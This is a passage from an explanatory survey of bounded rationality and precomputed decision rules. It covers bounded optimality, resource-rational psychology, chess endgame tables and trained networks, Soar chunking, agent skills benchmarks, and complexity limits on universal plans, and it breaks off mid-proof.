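The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes how some philosophers prefer to keep the ideal standard and ask real agents to come as close to it as they can. This advice can go wrong, as it does for the mail sorter. A network that read every code perfectly in 12 seconds would come closest to the ideal in accuracy, but it would never finish in time to sort a letter.

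### Programs that only need a faster machine

A little more memory or speed can change which program is best, so it is hard to prove anything general about exact bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property. Let V_min(l, M, n) be the worst result that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

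V_min(l, kM, n) ≥ V_min(l′, M, n),

where kM is the same machine running k times faster. In other words, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on the faster machine does at least as well as any rival does on the original.

This weaker standard allows a single program to handle unknown deadlines. The program runs the best method for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and gives its best answer so far when the deadline arrives. Suppose a rival method needs 5 seconds. The 8-second method is at least as good, and the program finishes it after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. Four times the speed is enough for any deadline, because even at the original speed the program always finishes a method at least as good as the rival in less than four times the rival's running time.

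The definition allows enormous factors as well as small ones like four. If the best program for a class of problems with checkable solutions has 1,000 bits, Levin's universal search can match it on a machine about 2^1000 times faster, and so counts as asymptotically optimal. Russell and Subramanian accept that the property is worth having only if the factor k is not enormous.

### Charging for computation, or limiting it

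In the mail sorter example, thinking longer is bad only because a letter may arrive in the meantime. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes two other ways to build computational limits into decision theory.

One approach is to have the agent choose a program and to make the agent's utility depend on both the resulting action and the program's complexity, such as its running time or memory use. In one example, an agent gets $1,000 for correctly judging whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. If longer running time lowers utility, the best program may be a quick test that passes if it doesn't find the answer soon.

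Such deductions could explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, gets 1 for a correct guess, and can read signals that are each right 70% of the time. If each signal it reads reduces its payoff by 0.02, and it must decide beforehand how many to read, it does best by reading five. It then guesses correctly 84% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.74 after the deductions. It ignores all later signals, even if they would have shown that the first five were misleading.

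The other way is to limit the agent's memory. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, and all it remembers is which state it is in. Halpern and colleagues consider an automaton that repeatedly chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. Conditions change with probability 0.001 each round. The risky action produces one of four signals, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good conditions and the same probabilities in the reverse order in bad ones.

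Their automaton moves up one state when it gets the first signal, moves down one when it gets the fourth, and ignores the other two. It takes the safe action only in the bottom state, which it occasionally leaves to try the risky action again. With five states it earns more than 0.4 per round, and with two it earns more than 0.15. An agent that always knew the conditions could average only 0.5, because they are good half the time. An agent that chose at random, or always took the risk, would average 0.

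This result is impressive for so little memory, but it depends on conditions changing slowly. If they changed every few rounds, the automaton would often detect good conditions just as they turned bad.

### Paying to depart from a default

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* puts a price on something more abstract than time or memory, namely how far the agent's choices depart from what it would do by default. Let p₀(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a by default, and p(a) the probability after it has thought. The agent chooses p to maximize

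Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)].

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as they move apart, and a higher β makes departures cheaper. The solution is

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βU(a)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities must add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has two actions, with utilities of 1 and 0, and by default chooses each half the time. With β = 1 it takes the better action 73% of the time, and with β = 5 it does so 99.3% of the time. At β = 1, taking the better action 73% of the time yields 0.62 after subtracting the information penalty. Always taking it would yield only 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 the agent gets by default.

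Bad habits persist in this model if departing from them is hard enough. If the agent takes the better action only 10% of the time by default, thinking raises this to 23% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 5.

The penalty in this formula depends only on how often the agent takes each action, not on how much computation it takes to find out which action is better. With two actions and an even default, the penalty for always choosing correctly is 0.69/β, whether the agent has to compare two price tags or determine whether a huge 3-SAT formula has a solution.

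Information cost and search time differ even in a simple search. If an agent draws options at random until it finds an acceptable one, the information cost is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. When one option in a million is acceptable instead of one in a thousand, the search takes a thousand times as long, but the information cost only doubles. Icard notes that physics gives the formula some support, because processing information takes energy, but calls it a "bold hypothesis" that the resources thinking actually uses are proportional to this measure. The model seems better suited to explaining habits and inconsistent choices than to showing which problems are too hard to solve.

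### Explaining how people think

Psychologists use the same standard to explain human thinking, an approach called resource-rational analysis. In Icard's formulation, the value of a program π is

V(π) = U(π) − C(π),

where U is how well it does the task and C is the cost of running it. The researcher specifies the task, the programs that a mind might be able to run and, in some studies, their costs. The next step is to work out which program is best and see whether people behave as if they were running it. As Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, point out, infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation. Assuming that the mind uses its resources well narrows the choice.

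*The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Callaway, 2026) offers the approach as an alternative to treating people's many biases as simple irrationality. Icard describes one example, John Anderson's work on how people sort objects into categories. In principle, someone predicting the features of a new object should consider every way of grouping the objects seen so far. Ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways and 20 in about 50 trillion, so Anderson could not calculate what his ideal model predicted. He assumed instead that the mind commits to the best grouping after each object. The revised model could explain why the order in which people see objects affects how they group them, whereas order makes no difference in the ideal calculation.

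In a more precise test in 2013, Richard Lewis and colleagues showed people six strings of four letters and asked whether all of them were words. The researchers already had good estimates of how long the eyes and hands take to respond to signals from the brain, so the program only had to set how much evidence to gather before looking at the next string and how much to gather before answering. They calculated the best settings for three payment schemes that rewarded speed and accuracy differently. People's behavior came close to the predictions in all three, and models without the bodily delays fit worse.

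### Who chooses the program?

Tash objects that bounded optimality only shifts the calculation from the agent to its designer. Finding the program that plays the best speed chess on a given computer may be as intractable as finding the ideal strategy. The designer also has limited computation, and to judge whether it was used well, we would have to treat the designer as another agent and evaluate it from outside. Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer, and that neither can apply the standard to itself.

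He is right that the definition does not make the best program easier to find. Icard cites work by Patricia Rich and colleagues, who argue that if finding the best program is intractable, we cannot rely on natural selection to find it either.

However, a designer may have years to choose a program that then has to act within seconds. The designer also doesn't need the very best one. Russell and Subramanian consider a sorter that has to learn its networks from examples. If each network's accuracy is within ε of the best possible for its speed, and the designer's estimate of that accuracy is off by at most δ, then the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most

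ε + 2δ.

With errors of one percentage point in the networks and half a point in the estimates, the loss is at most two points.

Nobody has a bound like this for chess. A designer can still play two programs against each other a few thousand times on the same computer and keep the winner. This can show which program is better, but not how far either is from the best possible program.

### Choosing the limits and the environments

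Critics of bounded optimality also object that any behavior is optimal under suitably chosen limits. A theorist can make any program optimal by assigning it a penalty of zero and every other program a penalty of 1,000. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* notes that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy maximizes.

The usual reply is that researchers should establish an agent's limits before they look at its behavior. Icard adds that any factor for converting effort into utility has to be the same for every program, which leaves less room to excuse behavior by adjusting the factor. The reading experiment does well by this standard, because the delays came from earlier research and the same delays had to fit three payment schemes. The explanation of first impressions does less well, because nobody measured how much utility to subtract for reading each signal.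 The best number of signals would be three if that amount were 0.04 instead of 0.02, and eleven if it were 0.01, so almost any stopping point would look rational for some amount.

It can also be hard to tell where a person's machine ends and the program begins. If impatience is part of the machine, someone who always takes the first option may be running the best program available to them. A sensible test is whether the person could become more patient with practice. If so, the impatience belongs to the program, and we can criticize it.

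Which program is best also depends on the environments the theorist assumes. In the example with two networks, running the fast one and then the slow one was best when letters came at random. If every letter came exactly 6 seconds after the last, that program would sort only half of them correctly, because the slow network would finish a second too late. Running the slow network alone would sort 90% correctly.

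Perfect rationality shares this weakness, since V(f, E) in its definition also depends on the environments. As Halpern and colleagues point out, if the agent chooses its program after it receives a prime number to test, the best program prints "prime" and stops. Likewise, if E contains only Schwarz's question about the factors of 82,717, the best program prints "181 and 457" without calculating anything. So for a single known question, bounded optimality requires the right answer, just as perfect rationality does. It allows for limited computation only when one program has to handle many possible questions. E should therefore include the whole range of situations the agent might face, though there is no exact rule for deciding that range.

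### When good thinking gives a bad answer

Even the best program will sometimes give a bad answer. That answer is still rational by Simon's procedural standard if it comes from a good process. David Thorstad argues in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* that we should judge the process and its result separately.

One of Thorstad's examples is Loeb, who is mildly curious whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. He thinks of two dozen facts that all favor Mainz, such as that it is a state capital, and stops there. But everything he knows, taken together, happens to support the opposite answer. Thorstad holds that Loeb's inquiry may be rational although his belief is not. In the reverse case, Gertrude, a store's head of security, has convincing evidence of shoplifting after one hour of video but watches all 17 hours. Her belief is rational, but her decision to keep watching is not.

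Thorstad gives two arguments for paying more attention to processes. The first is that limits on computation are mostly limits on inquiry. Anyone who knows a little algebra can believe Fermat's Last Theorem, but before the 1990s nobody could prove it. A theory that covers only the rationality of beliefs leaves out this difference between believing a theorem and proving it.

His second argument is that judging the belief alone can be misleading and unfair. Fatima, a working mother, has unpaid bills and doesn't know how she will heat her home. At the supermarket she decides that a familiar brand of beans is the better value, although the prices and weights she has seen imply that another brand is cheaper. Her belief is irrational by the usual standards, because her evidence is against it. But to get it right she would have had to work out the price per unit of weight, when she needed her attention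 for the problem of heating her home.

Some philosophers may reply that the belief is still mistaken, and Thorstad can agree. He argues that this verdict would not have helped Fatima in the shop, because she could have discovered the mistake only by doing the calculation she had good reason to skip. But she can assess a habit of picking familiar brands when she has more time, by looking at how well it usually works.

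## How are decision rules computed in advance, and what do they save?

A shopper who always buys the same brand of beans can compare the prices per gram once, at home, and use the result for months. She does the computation when she has more capacity to spare, rather than at the moment of choice. What an agent has stored determines how much it still has to compute when it acts.

An agent may have stored the result of one part of a larger calculation, such as the shortest way through eight of a driver's twenty stops. If it has stored the values of situations, such as the fact that a chess position is a draw, it still has to compare the situations that its possible moves lead to. If it has stored an action for a situation, it only has to recognize the situation. A stored method, such as a way to force checkmate with a rook, takes some work to run but can cover situations that nobody listed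 in advance.

### Results of subproblems

Dynamic programming, the method that found the shortest delivery route, solves each subproblem once and uses the result many times. It also works on the investor's task of choosing the most valuable set of items within a total weight of 265. Let B(i, w) be the highest value the investor can get from the first i items if the weight limit is w. If item i has value v and weight k, then

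B(i, w) = the larger of B(i − 1, w) and v + B(i − 1, w − k),

because the best set either leaves item i out or includes it and makes the best use of the remaining weight. (If k is more than w, the item has to stay out.) A computer starts with no items, where every value is 0, and fills in one row of a table for each further item.

For ten items the table has 2,660 entries, more than the 1,024 possible sets, so trying every set is quicker. For 40 items the table has 10,640 entries, but there are about 1.1 trillion sets. The table saves so much work because many different choices about the later items leave the same weight for the earlier ones, and the computer works out the best use of that weight only once. The finished table also gives the best value for every lower weight limit. But it needs a column for every possible limit, so measuring weights in grams instead of kilograms makes the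 table a thousand times larger.

Hashlife, a program by Bill Gosper that Sunehag gives as an example, stores results in a similar way. It simulates the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. For each new block of cells, it stores what the center will look like some steps later. When the same block appears again, it looks up the stored result instead of simulating those steps.

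### Values of situations: the endgame table

A chess endgame table gives the value of every position with a certain set of pieces. Take king and rook against king. Three pieces can stand on the board in fewer than 64³ = 262,144 ways, and either side may be about to move, so there are at most 524,288 positions. The computer works backwards from the end of the game:

1. It marks every position in which the player to move is in checkmate as lost.
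2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark. The positions left over are draws.

If the computer also records the round in which it marked each position, the table shows how far away checkmate is. With king and rook against king, a win never takes more than 16 moves, so the computer finishes after about thirty rounds. A player with the table tries each legal move, looks up the resulting position and picks the fastest win. The table contains no errors, and a few dozen lookups replace a search that might have to go 31 half-moves deep.

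In 2018, developers completed the Syzygy tables for chess positions with seven of the original 32 pieces left. The tables cover about 4.2 × 10^14 positions and take up about 18 terabytes.

### Actions for situations: the learned policy

The middle of a chess game has too many possible positions to list, so designers train neural networks to imitate the choices a search would make. AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2017, produces its own training examples. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that AlphaZero's network estimates a position's value and assigns a probability to each move, and that these outputs guide a search through possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays against itself using the moves the search selects, and training adjusts the network to match them. The improved network then guides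 the next search, which produces better examples.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, about 24 years of work for a single copy of Stockfish. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, the network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. It could not have played well from memory alone, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

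In fast online games against people, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among programs, where a player rated 400 points above its opponent should score about ten times as much.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |
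| AlphaZero (value network; 400 simulations per move) | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (value network; 400 simulations per move) | 2418 | 2858 |

The transformer should score about one point in twelve against the program used to train it. Adding search to AlphaZero and Leela improves each by more than 400 Elo points. So a network can store a good approximation of what search would find, but in chess, adding search still makes play much stronger.

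These figures include an improvement from *Stop Regressing* (2024). The original training counted a prediction as right only if it fell in the correct band of values. The new method also gives credit for neighboring bands, and with it the transformer matched AlphaZero's full search on chess puzzles. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network for playing strength instead of imitation. In one test position, it found the only drawing move and recognized that the defender could hold out indefinitely. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) repeats the imitation approach with Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

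A network that plays without search may still do something like planning internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network on puzzles with a single best line of play. A simple statistical model could use the network's internal activity to predict the best move two turns later, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity on the squares of that later move disrupted the network's choice of its current move much more than changing the activity on most other squares, so the network was using information about the future move. In 2025 Diogo Cruz found signs that the network processes more than one line of play and, in some positions, moves up to seven ahead.

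So training had stored something closer to a method than to a list of actions. This is good evidence of look-ahead in sharp tactical positions, but little evidence either way about quiet ones. The network also does the same amount of computation for every position, whereas a search can run longer on difficult ones. That probably explains part of the 400-point gap.

### Methods: chunking in Soar

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, is a general design for AI programs that turn their own deliberation into rules. A Soar program follows rules that specify what to do in situations with certain features. When its rules do not settle what to do next, it treats the choice as a subproblem and works on it, for example by simulating the options.

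Suppose such a program drives a truck 3.5 meters high and has no rule for choosing between two detours. It works through both and finds that the left one goes under a bridge 3 meters high, so it turns right. It then traces its reasoning and finds that the result depended on the heights of the truck and the bridge, but not on the truck's color or the day of the week. It stores a new rule with only the relevant facts as conditions: if one detour goes under a bridge lower than the truck, prefer the other.

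Soar's designers call this process chunking. The next time the program faces such a choice, the rule applies at once and no subproblem arises. Because the reasoning only compared two heights, the rule also covers other trucks and other bridges. But the rule repeats any mistake in the reasoning, so if the simulation ignored ice on the right-hand road, the rule will ignore it too. Anderson's theory of skill learning describes a similar change that takes practice, whereas Soar can form a rule after one case.

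### When a rule pays for itself

Soar had to solve the detour problem anyway, so its new rule took almost no extra computation and can save work the second time the problem comes up. An endgame table or a trained network takes a great deal of computation before anyone can use it.

Suppose that building a rule costs C, deliberating afresh costs d each time, and using the rule costs r. After n uses, an agent with the rule has spent C + nr, and an agent without it has spent nd. These are equal when

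n = C / (d − r).

If a rule takes 600 minutes to build and replaces 30 minutes of deliberation with 1 minute of use, each use saves 29 minutes. The break-even number of uses, n, is 600/29, or about 20.7, so the rule saves time overall from the 21st use onward.

The rule may also choose worse than fresh deliberation would. If this happens with probability e, and each error costs L on average in the same units, then

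n = C / (d − r − eL).

If the rule errs in 5% of uses and each error loses 100 minutes on average, it takes 25 uses to recover the time spent computing the rule. If each error loses 580 minutes, the average loss is 29 minutes per use, which cancels the whole saving, so the rule never recovers that time.

A minute at the moment of choice is often worth more than a minute beforehand. If it is worth ten times as much, and the rule makes no errors, each use saves the equivalent of 290 earlier minutes, and the third use makes up for the time spent computing the rule. If the agent has only five minutes to decide, it cannot deliberate for 30, so it should compare the rule with the best it could do in five.

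An agent that can check answers can avoid most of the risk of a bad rule. Sunehag describes a system that alternates between steps of a stored routine and steps of an exhaustive search. If the routine finishes first and its answer passes the check, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, the search continues. A useless routine adds about as much work as the search takes, plus the work of checking and switching, but it cannot cause a wrong answer.

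Sunehag's treatment of costs over future tasks also includes upkeep, which an agent has to pay whether or not it uses the rule. Over H periods, a rule is worth having if

H × (S − K) > C,

where S is the average saving per period and K is the upkeep. Suppose the rule that saves 29 minutes per use needs a minute of upkeep a day, perhaps to check that it is still correct. If the agent uses it every day, it pays for itself in 22 days. If the agent uses it every tenth day, it takes 316 days. If the agent uses it every thirtieth day, it saves less than a minute a day on average, so it never pays for itself.

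Sometimes it is better to skip a rule's upkeep and risk having to rebuild it. If the chance of losing the rule is one in a thousand each day, and rebuilding it takes 600 minutes, skipping upkeep adds an average of 0.6 minutes of rebuilding a day, which is less time than the upkeep takes. Sunehag compares complete plans for the future instead of judging each rule separately, because rules can compete for the same storage. The comparison also includes the work of deciding what to build.

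An agent often cannot know how many times it will use a rule. A standard solution is to deliberate each time until the extra work of deliberating adds up to about the work of building the rule, and then build it. In the example without errors or upkeep, the agent would deliberate 20 times and build the rule if the problem came up again. It would never do more than twice as much work as an agent that knew the number of uses from the start.

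### How much search can training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training can reduce the search a program needs during play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the programs at different stages of training and rated them by having them play one another. On the largest board, Jones also varied the number of positions a program searched before each move, from 1 to 512. A program with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

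Whether more training is worth the reduction in search depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose its original training used as much computation as it uses to search on a million moves. Training it ten times as much adds the computation of nine million more moves and cuts the search on each later move by 14/15, so it reduces total computation after about 9.6 million moves. The next tenfold increase adds ten times as much computation but saves only a fifteenth as much per move, so it takes about 150 times as many moves, or roughly 1.4 billion, to reduce the total.

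Jones had thought of play as needing much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the program's choices in every position it might meet. More training can replace search only up to a point, because a program must search at least one position. The training needed for perfect play also grew about sevenfold with each cell added to the board's width and length, so training in advance did not remove the difficulty of larger boards.

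### Language models that work ahead

Language models can do some of their work before a question arrives. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, split mathematics problems into a background text and a question. The model first read the background and wrote down inferences that might be useful. Later it received its notes and the question.

In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. From these rules alone, one can work out that Bob can win exactly when the number of counters leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. The question then asks how many stacks of up to 2,024 counters Bob can win with, and only the counting is left. (The answer is 809.)

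On both school-level and competition problems, models that had written notes on the background in advance needed only about a fifth as much output after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. Writing the notes also took work, so the total did not necessarily fall. With ten questions about the same background, the average amount of work per question was up to 2.5 times lower, if output produced while someone is waiting counts ten times as much as output produced in advance. Working ahead was less worthwhile with fewer questions, and it helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. When the models had plenty of time to think after the question, they often did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because the notes contained irrelevant material.

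Notes about one background are of little use for the next. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) stored short methods that apply to many problems. A model solved a problem, reviewed its solution, and wrote down any steps that might be useful again, each with a name and a one-line instruction. One entry is the rule for counting overlapping cases. For example, to find the chance that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5, the model adds each die's chance of showing a 5 and subtracts the chance that both do, which gives 11/36.

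When models received relevant handbook entries along with a new problem, they wrote up to 46% less reasoning with similar or better accuracy. They had to read more, but reading takes a model much less time than writing. When a model retried problems using entries from its own earlier attempts, however, it wrote more than when it criticized and revised its answer, though it was up to 10% more accurate.

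The 46% also leaves out the tokens (words or pieces of words) used to make the handbook. For the competition problems, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 60 earlier problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per solution. Those solutions could total up to 15.7 million tokens, before any reviewing. If the handbook saved 5,000 tokens per problem, it would take about 3,100 problems to save that many.

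Didolkar and colleagues also trained other models on solutions written with the handbook, then tested them without it. These models had learned the handbook's methods and no longer needed to look them up. They were more accurate than models trained on ordinary solutions and usually wrote less.

### Stored skills for AI agents

Many developers now give AI agents "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with ready-made programs, for a particular type of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 87 tasks to test 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. Skills selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7), probably because the models already knew more of the relevant mathematical methods.

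On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills made results worse. Some prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, some replaced a better approach that the agent would otherwise have used, and some sent it to a tool it could not get to work. The average gain is probably also inflated, because the designers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, started from the skills instead of the tasks and found almost no benefit. They took 98 public programming skills and wrote ten assignments suited to each. Agents passed an average of 76.6% of the checks without the skills and 76.9% with them. Only four skills helped significantly, and two did significant harm. Chance would produce about five significant results among 98 tests at the significance threshold used, so some of the six may be flukes.

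The most helpful skill raised the pass rate by 17.7 points by getting agents to use a software library that the assignments expected and that they otherwise often left out. The most harmful skill lowered it by 17 points, partly because agents copied its templates and put files in the wrong place, against explicit instructions.

Whether a skill helps also depends on the agent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the *SkillsBench* tasks on nine combinations of model and software. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. This fits Russell and Subramanian's view that the best program depends on the machine, since a procedure one agent follows easily may be too hard for another. Agents may also have to find the right skill themselves, and *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026)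 reports that this removes much of the benefit.

Skills that agents write for themselves have done badly in tests that use each skill only once. In *SkillsBench*, three combinations wrote their own skills for each task before attempting it, and scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, sometimes the writing took effort away from the task, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but stated with confidence. *FinSkillBench* (2026) reports that self-written skills also usually failed to help with investment tasks when the agent had to write the skill, reload it and solve the problem within 12 turns. The break-even formula predicts these results, because an agent that uses a rule only once does all the work of building it and has no later uses to make up for that work.

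Skills that agents write for themselves seem more useful when the agents keep them for later tasks. In *SEAR* (2026), AI models wrote programs to control robots and built up a library of code and notes over a series of tasks. For one model, Kimi K3, the library lowered scores by 26 points over the first seven steps but raised them by 24 to 35 points from step 28 onwards. Claude Opus used 202 different skills 660 times in the first half of one series, or about three times each. The gains came mainly on tasks that the models usually failed on their own. The most frequently used tenth of the skills in each library accounted for 40% to 68% of uses, and most of the stored material was never used.

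## Can a small store of rules cover every situation?

The simplest store of rules is a table that lists an action for every situation. A robot with 30 yes-or-no sensors can receive about 1.07 billion combinations of readings. At one byte per entry, the table fits on a cheap phone, and a planning program that chose actions for a thousand situations a second could fill it in under two weeks. With 300 sensors, the table needs about 2 × 10^90 entries, which no machine could store.

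An agent doesn't need the table if a shorter rule gives the same actions. For example, the rule "stop if any bumper is touching something" covers every combination of readings from 300 bumpers, and a circuit of 299 two-input gates can apply it.

In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that such short rules are extremely rare. With n sensors there are 2^(2^n) possible yes-or-no rules, since each of the 2^n combinations can get either answer. There are far fewer small circuits. A gate with two inputs can be of 16 types, and each input comes from a sensor or another gate, so the number of circuits with g gates is at most

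16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1).

With 30 sensors and ten million gates, there are about 2^(505 million) possible circuits, but about 2^(1,074 million) rules. Each circuit computes only one rule, so ten million gates are too few for all but a tiny fraction of the rules. With n sensors, almost every rule needs at least about 2^n/n gates. For 300 sensors that is around 7 × 10^87 gates, which is hardly more practical than storing the table.

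But a typical rule in Shannon's count is as random as if someone had tossed a coin for every combination of readings. Useful policies are much more regular. A driver at a closed road turns the same way whatever the color of the car behind, and every sensor that never matters halves the number of cases to distinguish. If only 20 of the 300 sensors matter, a table of about a million entries is enough. Shannon's proof also doesn't identify any particular rule that needs a large circuit, so it cannot show that the policy an agent wants needs one.

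### The dispute over universal plans

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed choosing a response to every situation in advance. A classical planning program starts from one situation and produces a list of actions, which may be useless once something unexpected happens. Schoppers's program received only a goal and worked out suitable reactions to the situations it anticipated. His example was a robot that stacks blocks while a baby occasionally knocks them down.

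In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected, with a count like Shannon's, that a universal plan will generally grow exponentially with the number of sensors if every combination of readings is possible. He expected the same of real tasks, because good decisions can depend on many details. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once, put the second one down first, or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice may depend on whose baby it is. As a test case, Ginsberg offered the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks, which can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways, to spell "fruitcake".

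Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied with Blockhead, a program that uses a circuit of 152 gates to copy any stack of lettered blocks. Chapman ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. The circuit moves a few markers around the scene and gets information only about the marked places, not a list of where all the blocks are. To add a block to the copy, it reads the next letter in the original stack, marks a block with that letter, clears anything on top of that block onto the table, and moves the block into place. These steps don't depend on the letters or positions of the other blocks.

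Chapman also pointed out that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, so it would equally prove that vision and business data processing are impossible. This objection is correct, and Ginsberg had partly anticipated it. A planning program also runs on gates, so the count seems to rule out planning as well. Ginsberg exempted planning programs because people manage to figure out what to do, and he hoped programs could do the same. He admitted that this argument was delicate.

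Blockhead is less convincing. Its simulated vision gets the blocks' positions directly from the program that simulates them, and finding a block with a given letter counts as a single operation. Ginsberg had already complained that another researcher solved the fruitcake problem by inventing sensors for it. Much of that complaint doesn't apply to Blockhead, because most of its visual operations would also be useful for other tasks. But Chapman himself says that stacking blocks is easy, and nobody doubted that easy tasks can be done by short methods.

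Ginsberg showed that we can't assume a small universal plan exists, and Chapman showed that a huge number of situations does not rule one out. The disagreement was also narrower than the titles of the articles suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended stored reactions as a way of using more memory to respond faster. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that cover all situations from stored results that cover some. He had never objected to preparing for the likely situations.

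### Small, fast and complete

In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved a theorem that limits what preparation can achieve, even for highly structured problems. Suppose a designer has unlimited time to prepare notes for all problems of a given size, but the length of the notes must be at most polynomial in that size. The agent then receives one of the problems and must solve it in polynomial time using the notes. Karp and Lipton proved that if such notes were enough for every problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

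The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes that starts with P and NP. A typical NP question is whether there is a safe route through a given storm. At the next level, a question might be whether every possible storm has a safe route, and higher levels alternate "every" and "there is" more times. Most theorists believe that every level contains problems that are not in the level below, though nobody has proved it. The theorem's proof runs roughly as follows:

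1. Suppose that, with the right short notes, a fast program can find a safe route through any storm that has one.
2. Then every storm has a safe route exactly if there are notes with which the program finds a safe route through every storm.
3. Nobody has to trust the notes, because it is easy to check whether a route is safe.
4. So any question of the form "for every x, is there a y?" can be turned into one of the form "is there an x that works for every y?" Repeating this step reduces every higher level of the hierarchy to the second.

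*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) applied the theorem to universal plans. For each n, the paper describes a single planning world in which every 3-SAT formula with n variables corresponds to a starting situation. The agent sets each variable to true or false once, then ticks the clauses made true by those settings. Clauses that are not in the formula start out ticked, and the goal is to tick the rest. Every action has a predictable result, the agent can see the full situation, and no plan needs more than 8n³ + 2n steps, or 8,020 for ten variables. Even so, a small and fast universal plan that reached the goal whenever possible would serve as Karp and Lipton's notes for 3-SAT, and the hierarchy would collapse.

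The difficulty comes from requiring the plan to be both small and fast. A complete table is fast to use but has exponentially many entries, while an ordinary planning program, though small, may take exponential time. Sunehag describes the same trade-off for computation in general, where producing a result with less work can require a much longer description.

Jonsson and Backstrom also report a 1994 theorem by Bart Selman about stacking blocks. Unless every NP problem has short notes of Karp and Lipton's kind, no small and fast universal plan can reach every goal in the fewest moves. Blockhead is consistent with this theorem because it often makes more moves than necessary. For example, it may dig a block out of a pile when another block with the same letter is free. So 152 gates are enough for every arrangement only if the agent accepts wasted moves, which is usually a sensible compromise.

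### Simple worlds with no short policy

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) showed that some worlds with short descriptions almost certainly have no good policy that is also short. Such policies differ from the shortest delivery route, which takes a long time to find but only a few lines to write down.

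The worlds in their theorem consist of n yes-or-no facts. The next value of each fact depends only on the agent's action and a few of the current facts, so the whole description is short. The proof uses an interrogation in which a questioner with limited time tosses coins to choose questions, and a respondent with unlimited computing power tries to convince the questioner that the answer to some hard problem is yes. Complexity theorists had shown around 1990 that every PSPACE problem has an interrogation of this kind. If the answer is yes, a good enough respondent always succeeds, and if it is no, every respondent almost always fails. Allender and colleagues turn the interrogation into a decision problem:

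1. The questioner's memory is the state of the world, and the agent plays the respondent. Its actions are the bits of its answers, and it gets a reward only if it convinces the questioner.
2. If a small circuit contained a good policy for this world, a computer could play both sides, tossing the questioner's coins and using the circuit to answer.
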